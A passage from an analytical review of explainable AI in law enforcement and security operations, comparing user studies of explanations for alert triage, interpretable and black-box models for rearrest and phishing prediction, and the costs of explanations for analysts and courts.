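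Every participant saw an explanation with the recommendation, so the experiment can't show that explanations helped. The confidence bar comes closest to a baseline. Rajhans doesn't report how often the recommendations were right. If they usually were, a style that only made people agree with them more often would also have raised accuracy. A "trust calibration" score rose from 54 to 78 between the first style and the last, but it came from a questionnaire about trust and didn't compare that trust with the system's reliability.

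Participants also took only about 20 seconds per alert, while Moosmann and colleagues cite a study in which analysts took a median of ten minutes to investigate one. Rajhans calls the resulting design advice preliminary.

In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that selects which information to show about an alert. It learned from simulated analysts which information to select. Thirteen people, only one of whom had ever used an intrusion detection system, classified four alerts in each of three conditions: with all the available information, with only the assistant's selection, and with the selection plus the option of bringing back the rest.

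People gave 34 correct answers out of 52 (65.4%) with all the information and 45 out of 52 (86.5%) with the selection. With the selection, they also took less time, 142 seconds per alert instead of 187, but trusted the explanations slightly less.

Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, harmless activity that the underlying model tended to mistake for an attack. Each person saw one such alert per condition. None of the 13 people got it right when shown all the information, but seven did when shown only the selected information. The overall gain is statistically significant, but it depends on very few alerts.

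When people could bring back the rest of the information, accuracy returned to 65.4%. This condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Some participants said that the two views showed different evidence and that they weren't sure which to believe. This result is a problem for security work, because an experienced analyst would not accept a tool that hides part of the log.

All three conditions seem to have included SHAP explanations, so the experiment tested how to select evidence rather than whether explanations help. Its result fits the field study, in which analysts had the information they needed but couldn't find it, and the fraud analysts' request for a screen that highlights the relevant details. A selection can still mislead if it leaves out the decisive record, and non-experts may be less likely than analysts to notice that it's missing.

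### How far these results apply

The experiments differ in how far they meet the conditions for a direct test.

| Experiment | Working practitioners | Compared with unexplained output | Known right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selten and colleagues | 124 | Yes | No |
| Mehrotra and colleagues | None (12 retired) | Yes | Assigned by the researchers |
| Jesus and colleagues | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same 3 | Yes | Yes |
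| Rajhans | 12 | No | Yes |
| Singh and colleagues | None | No | Yes |

Only the two fraud experiments meet all three conditions, and both rely on the same three analysts. Their thousands of decisions show fairly precisely how those three work, but not how much other analysts vary. Neither experiment used a language model or tested police officers.

Researchers use stand-ins because practitioners are hard to recruit. Mehrotra and colleagues recruited retired police officers after serving ones hesitated to take part amid discussion of the EU's AI Act. Moosmann and colleagues searched for earlier work on explanations for analysts and found 55 papers with user studies, only 14 of which stated that all participants worked in SOCs.

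Testing lay people in place of professionals could bias the results in either direction. Lay people may have no prior opinion about an alert, so experiments with them may exaggerate overreliance and miss confirmation bias. Non-experts also have more to gain from help, so the improvement with ContextBuddy might be smaller among analysts who already know which fields to read.

None of these experiments tested managers. Rajhans recommends a high-level summary for executives but did not test one with them, and Rastogi and colleagues quote a SOC manager's preferences without observing any decisions. An experiment could give managers the same case with the analyst's reason, the model's reason or neither, and compare how they assign their staff.

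## Does a system have to be less accurate to be explainable?

An agency that wants explanations may face three problems. It may have to use a simpler model that makes more mistakes, a language model may answer less accurately when it also has to give reasons, and staff need time to read those reasons. Any of these problems can occur without the others.

### Models simple enough to read

Interpretable models need no separate explanation, because a person can read the whole calculation. Models that nobody can read are called black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. The claim is mainly about structured data, such as a table of people's ages and previous arrests. With data like this, short lists of rules and simple weighted sums are often about as accurate as random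 forests or neural networks.

One of Rudin's main examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found three rules that did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. To find such rules, CORELS searches for the list $f$ that minimises

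$$\text{share of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules in } f$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. By setting $\lambda$, the developer can choose how much accuracy to give up for a shorter list, and can check whether a longer list would be more accurate.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it seems, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and, according to Rudin, people could probably understand it if its owner published it. A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO was a better test. FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, but Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports that the two kinds of model performed equally well on FICO's data.

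Readable models can improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on a fixed set of data. The larger gains came from reading the models to find and correct mistakes in the data. But developers and power engineers made those corrections over the course of a project, which an analyst with four minutes per alert can't do.

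Rudin also expects simple models to do well because many different models usually fit a limited set of data about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely it is that one is simple. In AIhub's interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), Rudin adds that random noise in the data makes it more likely that one of these models is simple, and that mathematical proofs now support the claim under general conditions.

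This argument is strongest for predictions about people's future behaviour. Whether someone commits a crime in the next two years depends on events that aren't in any tabular data. An email, however, is already fraudulent or genuine when it arrives, and its text often contains good evidence of which it is, so a complex model has more to detect.

### The case for a right to readable models

Garrett and Rudin argue in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics* (2023) and *The Right to a Glass Box* (2024) that courts and lawmakers should recognise a right to interpretable AI in criminal cases, and that the government should have to justify any exception. Their evidence differs between applications.

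| Application | Evidence | What it shows about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting rearrest | Very small models match COMPAS and more complex machine learning | Readable models lose little or nothing |
| DNA from several people | A judge ordered the release of New York City's software, which revealed concerns about its accuracy, and the city later stopped using it | Secrecy can hide errors |
| Facial recognition | A US government study of 189 algorithms found that Black faces were misidentified up to 100 times as often as white ones | Black boxes can make serious errors |
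| Recognising birds in photographs | A neural network that compares parts of a photograph with parts of its training pictures matched ordinary networks | Some image models can show their reasoning at little cost |

Only the evidence on rearrest and birds compares readable models with black boxes. The DNA example is about secrecy, not complexity. *From understanding to justifying* (Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues, 2024) reports that statisticians understand every parameter in the usual DNA software. Publishing the formula would therefore not make the software less accurate, though it might reduce the company's sales.

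Garrett and Rudin's second argument doesn't depend on the models being equally good. Criminal records contain many errors and gaps. In 2021, Virginia's sentencing commission found that 49% of the drug cases it examined did not record the type of drug. A lawyer can see which entries an interpretable model used and check them against the case file, but can't do that with a black box.

Legal scholars disagree about whether interpretable models perform worse. Babic and Cohen (2023) also distrust explanations added to black boxes afterwards, which they call "insincere-by-design", but they think interpretable models bring "real trade-offs" in performance. Garrett and Rudin themselves accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for images, sound and large bodies of text, which covers most of the work that investigators give to language models.

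Rudin has also proposed a more modest rule that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A police force could require this in its contracts without waiting for a law.

### Readable models and language models on phishing emails

A table of arrests has columns that already mean something, but an email has no such columns, so someone has to turn it into features first. The usual readable method is to count words. Training gives each word or pair of words a weight, and the software adds up the weights of those in the email to calculate a score.

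In *Adversarial Robustness of Phishing Email Detection*, Ahmed and Pourmoafi (2026) compared a model of this kind with DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019. Both learned from the same collection of 82,255 emails.

| Test emails | Word weights | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 16,451 emails like those in training | 98.59% | 99.04% |
| 5,000 phishing emails written by a program | 85.04% | 88.98% |
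| 275 emails altered to evade detection | 64.00% | 63.64% |

The gap on ordinary emails is less than half a percentage point, but in a large organisation it could mean hundreds of extra false alarms a day. Ahmed and Pourmoafi imagine an organisation that receives 50,000 emails a day, of which 1,000 are phishing. At the error rates measured on ordinary emails, the word-weight model would raise about 770 false alarms a day and DistilBERT about 330. Each would miss about a dozen phishing emails.

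Both models did badly on the altered emails. Labeling them all as phishing would have scored 59%. Most of the models' mistakes were false alarms on legitimate emails, which attackers have little reason to alter. Of the 163 altered phishing emails, the word-weight model caught 142 and DistilBERT caught 148, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The word-weight model is also only partly readable, because its 20,000 weights are too many for anyone to keep in mind. But the 17-word fraud email contains at most 33 words and word pairs, so an investigator could see every weight that contributed to its score, and that explanation would have perfect fidelity.

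Larger language models probably have a bigger advantage on varied or unfamiliar messages. *Trustworthiness Calibration Framework for Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 0.961 for GPT-4 and 0.932 for DeBERTa, a much smaller model. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of phishing emails caught with the share of flags that are correct. The largest gaps were on modern emails with varied language.

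*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (Topcuoglu, Akhavani et al., 2026) tested nine language models on 2,742 real messages of many kinds. The best scored only 64–65%, partly because the models had to choose among "scam", "clean" and "uncertain". People had labelled 29% of the messages "uncertain", often because the text alone didn't show whether they were scams. A smaller BERT model trained specifically on scams did worse than the best language models and did poorly on unfamiliar scams.

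None of these comparisons tested a word-weight model and a current frontier model on the same messages. The models that Topcuoglu and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are far more capable. The half-point gap with DistilBERT therefore likely understates the accuracy an agency would give up today by using a word-weight model, at least on messages unlike those in the training data. The result can be reversed with structured data. Klymenko's statistical detectors identified the causes of sensor incidents better than language models did.

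Researchers can't yet make the language model itself readable. In the AIhub interview, Rudin says they have "no idea" how, because they don't know what interpretability would mean for such a model. As a compromise, an agency could have a language model answer fixed questions about each email, such as whether it names a new account, and add up the answers on a short scoresheet. Anyone could read the scoresheet, but someone would still need to check the language model's answers.

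### What asking for reasons does to accuracy

The reasons a model writes can make its verdict better or worse only if it writes them before the verdict. Even when the reasons come afterwards, the request for them may affect the verdict, because it is in the prompt from the start.

Experiments on phishing show that changing the prompt can raise or lower accuracy. In *LLM-Powered Intent-Based Categorization of Phishing Emails*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2025) had four models classify 100 emails and justify each verdict. They then repeated the test with a prompt that also asked for the type of attack.

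| Model | Verdict and justification | Verdict, type of attack and justification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97% | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96% | 89% |
| Phi-4 | 90% | 93% |
| Qwen (7B) | 44% | 25% |

Each percentage point represents one email, so the smaller changes could be due to chance. Both prompts asked for a justification, so the experiment shows the effect of asking for more detail but doesn't test whether asking for a justification at all has an effect.

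A strict format can also worsen a model's performance. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average F1 score of 0.793 with a plain prompt and 0.657 with a structured template, on a set of emails of which 10% were phishing. Grok-3's score fell by 0.230. Asking for step-by-step reasoning produced the best single score, 0.865 for a Claude model, but its results varied a lot between models, and GPT-4o scored 0.864 with the plain prompt.

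Topcuoglu and colleagues found that tailored prompts raised a small Llama model's score from 50% to 57%, but could lower the score of the strongest OpenAI model they tested. One prompt asked for the best argument on each side before the verdict. Others supplied a list of warning signs or a safety check of any links, so asking the model for reasons may not fully explain the gain.

Explanations can also help when they are part of the instructions. Dhaini and colleagues gave models a few worked examples before each question and found that adding an explanation to each example often improved accuracy on classification tasks, though results on maths problems were mixed. More reasoning doesn't always help. For example, gpt-oss-20b gave no better answers to forensic questions at its highest reasoning level.

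These results are too inconsistent to support a general rule, but an agency can measure the effect on its own model. It could run a few hundred closed cases through the model several times, with and without a request for reasons. If the request lowers accuracy, the agency can get the verdict first and ask for reasons in a separate call. The request then can't affect the verdict, but the agency still needs to test the fidelity of the reasons.

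### When an explanation costs more than it saves

Reading time matters most when there are more alerts than analysts can review. Suppose an analyst has 400 minutes per shift to review 100 alerts, and each takes four minutes. The model's verdict is wrong on ten of them, and the analyst catches four of those errors.

An explanation that takes one minute to read raises the time per alert to five minutes. The analyst then reviews only 80 alerts, which contain about eight errors, and the other 20 keep the model's verdict.

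| | No explanations | Explanations catch 45% of errors | Explanations catch 60% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts reviewed | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Errors among them | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Errors caught | 4.0 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

In the middle column, the explanations make the analyst better at spotting errors, but the team catches fewer of them. In general, if reviewing an alert takes $t$ minutes, reading the explanation adds $e$ minutes, and the share of errors caught changes from $c_0$ to $c_1$, explanations are worthwhile only if

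$$\frac{c_1}{c_0}>\frac{t+e}{t}$$

Here the explanations add 25% to the time, so the share of errors caught must rise by more than 25%, from 40% to above 50%. In Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment, fraud analysts took 14% to 31% longer with explanations than with the score alone, and their decisions were no better.

Explanations are easier to justify when an analyst opens them only for doubtful alerts. If doubtful alerts make up 20% of the total but contain half the errors, explanations are worthwhile once the analyst catches more than 44% of those errors. The analyst needs a way to tell which alerts are doubtful, such as a score close to the threshold.

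The calculation changes if the queue is short or the explanation replaces other reading. With 80 alerts per shift, the analyst can read every explanation and still finish. In a longer queue, an explanation that cut the review from four minutes to three would let the analyst finish 133 alerts, and the team would catch more errors as long as the analyst still spotted over 30% of those in the alerts reviewed. In either case, the agency should subtract from the number of errors caught any correct verdicts that the analyst overturns.

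### The accuracy of the person and the system together

Suppliers usually advertise the accuracy of the model alone, but if a person makes the final decision, the agency needs to know how often that decision is right. Garrett and Rudin note that an evaluation can include the person using the tool. A hypothetical comparison over 1,000 alerts shows why it should include them.

| | Readable model | Black box |
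|---|---|---|
| Correct alone | 900 | 930 |
| Errors the analyst corrects | 50 of 100 | 15 of 70 |
| Correct verdicts the analyst overturns | 10 | 10 |
| Correct in the end | 940 | 935 |

The black box is three points more accurate than the explainable system when each is used alone, but half a point less accurate when each is used with an analyst. If the analyst corrected 25 of the black box's errors instead of 15, the black box would be more accurate again, with 945 correct answers.

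The figures in the table favor the readable model. In Haag's analysis, explanations led to roughly one more correct decision in 100 on average. If a readable model helps analysts no more than that, it can make up for about one percentage point of lost accuracy but not three. Readable models may help more than ordinary explanations do, since they show the real calculation, but an agency would have to test this with its own staff. Some analysts told Rastogi and colleagues that they would trade accuracy for better explanations, but an agency shouldn't rely on what its staff say they would accept.

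### When a validated black box may be better

Durán and colleagues, of Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, argue that a court can have good reason to believe the output of a system that nobody can explain. Their examples are face-comparison and voice-comparison software.

In a voice comparison, a neural network turns two recordings into a similarity score. The examiner also runs the system on many pairs of recordings from known speakers, made in conditions like those of the case. If 20% of same-speaker pairs and 0.2% of different-speaker pairs score about the same as the recordings in the case, that score is 100 times more likely if the speaker is the same than if the speakers are different. The examiner can explain this ratio to a court and report how often the method fails in such tests, without knowing what the network's parameters mean.

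The test recordings have to resemble those in the case. If the examiner overlooks background noise or a bad phone line, the ratio may be far too high or too low. Measured error rates can also go out of date quickly, so an agency that relies on them has to keep measuring them. In the phishing results, the models' accuracy fell from 99% on familiar emails to 64% when someone deliberately changed the wording.

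Durán and colleagues also argue that accuracy isn't enough. They cite a 2016 study whose software supposedly identified criminals from photographs of their faces with about 95% accuracy. An explanation could have pointed to the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose, but no scientific theory connects those features with crime. Faces and voices, by contrast, are known to contain information about identity. A court should therefore ask how often a method is right, whether it makes scientific sense, and whether qualified people are using it.

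Explanations can still help the laboratory that validates such a tool. *Digital Forensic AI You Can Explain* examined two models that identify which camera recorded a video. Both were very accurate, but the parts of the image that most influenced their results varied and depended on what the video showed. A specialist would want to investigate that before using the models in a case, whereas a juror could do little with the information.

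A validated black box is therefore a reasonable choice when the question is narrow, the agency has many test cases with known answers, and the user couldn't check an explanation. Rudin accepts black boxes where a person can verify or correct the output, as when a doctor adjusts a computer-drawn outline of an organ. Similarly, when a model finds a message on a phone, an investigator can open the original to check it.

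The case is much weaker when someone has to justify singling out a person. From an error rate of 1%, the supplier whose payment the company froze can learn how often the system is wrong, but has nothing specific to dispute. The case is also weaker for a summary of a suspect's messages, because a summary can go wrong in many ways and no single error rate covers them all.
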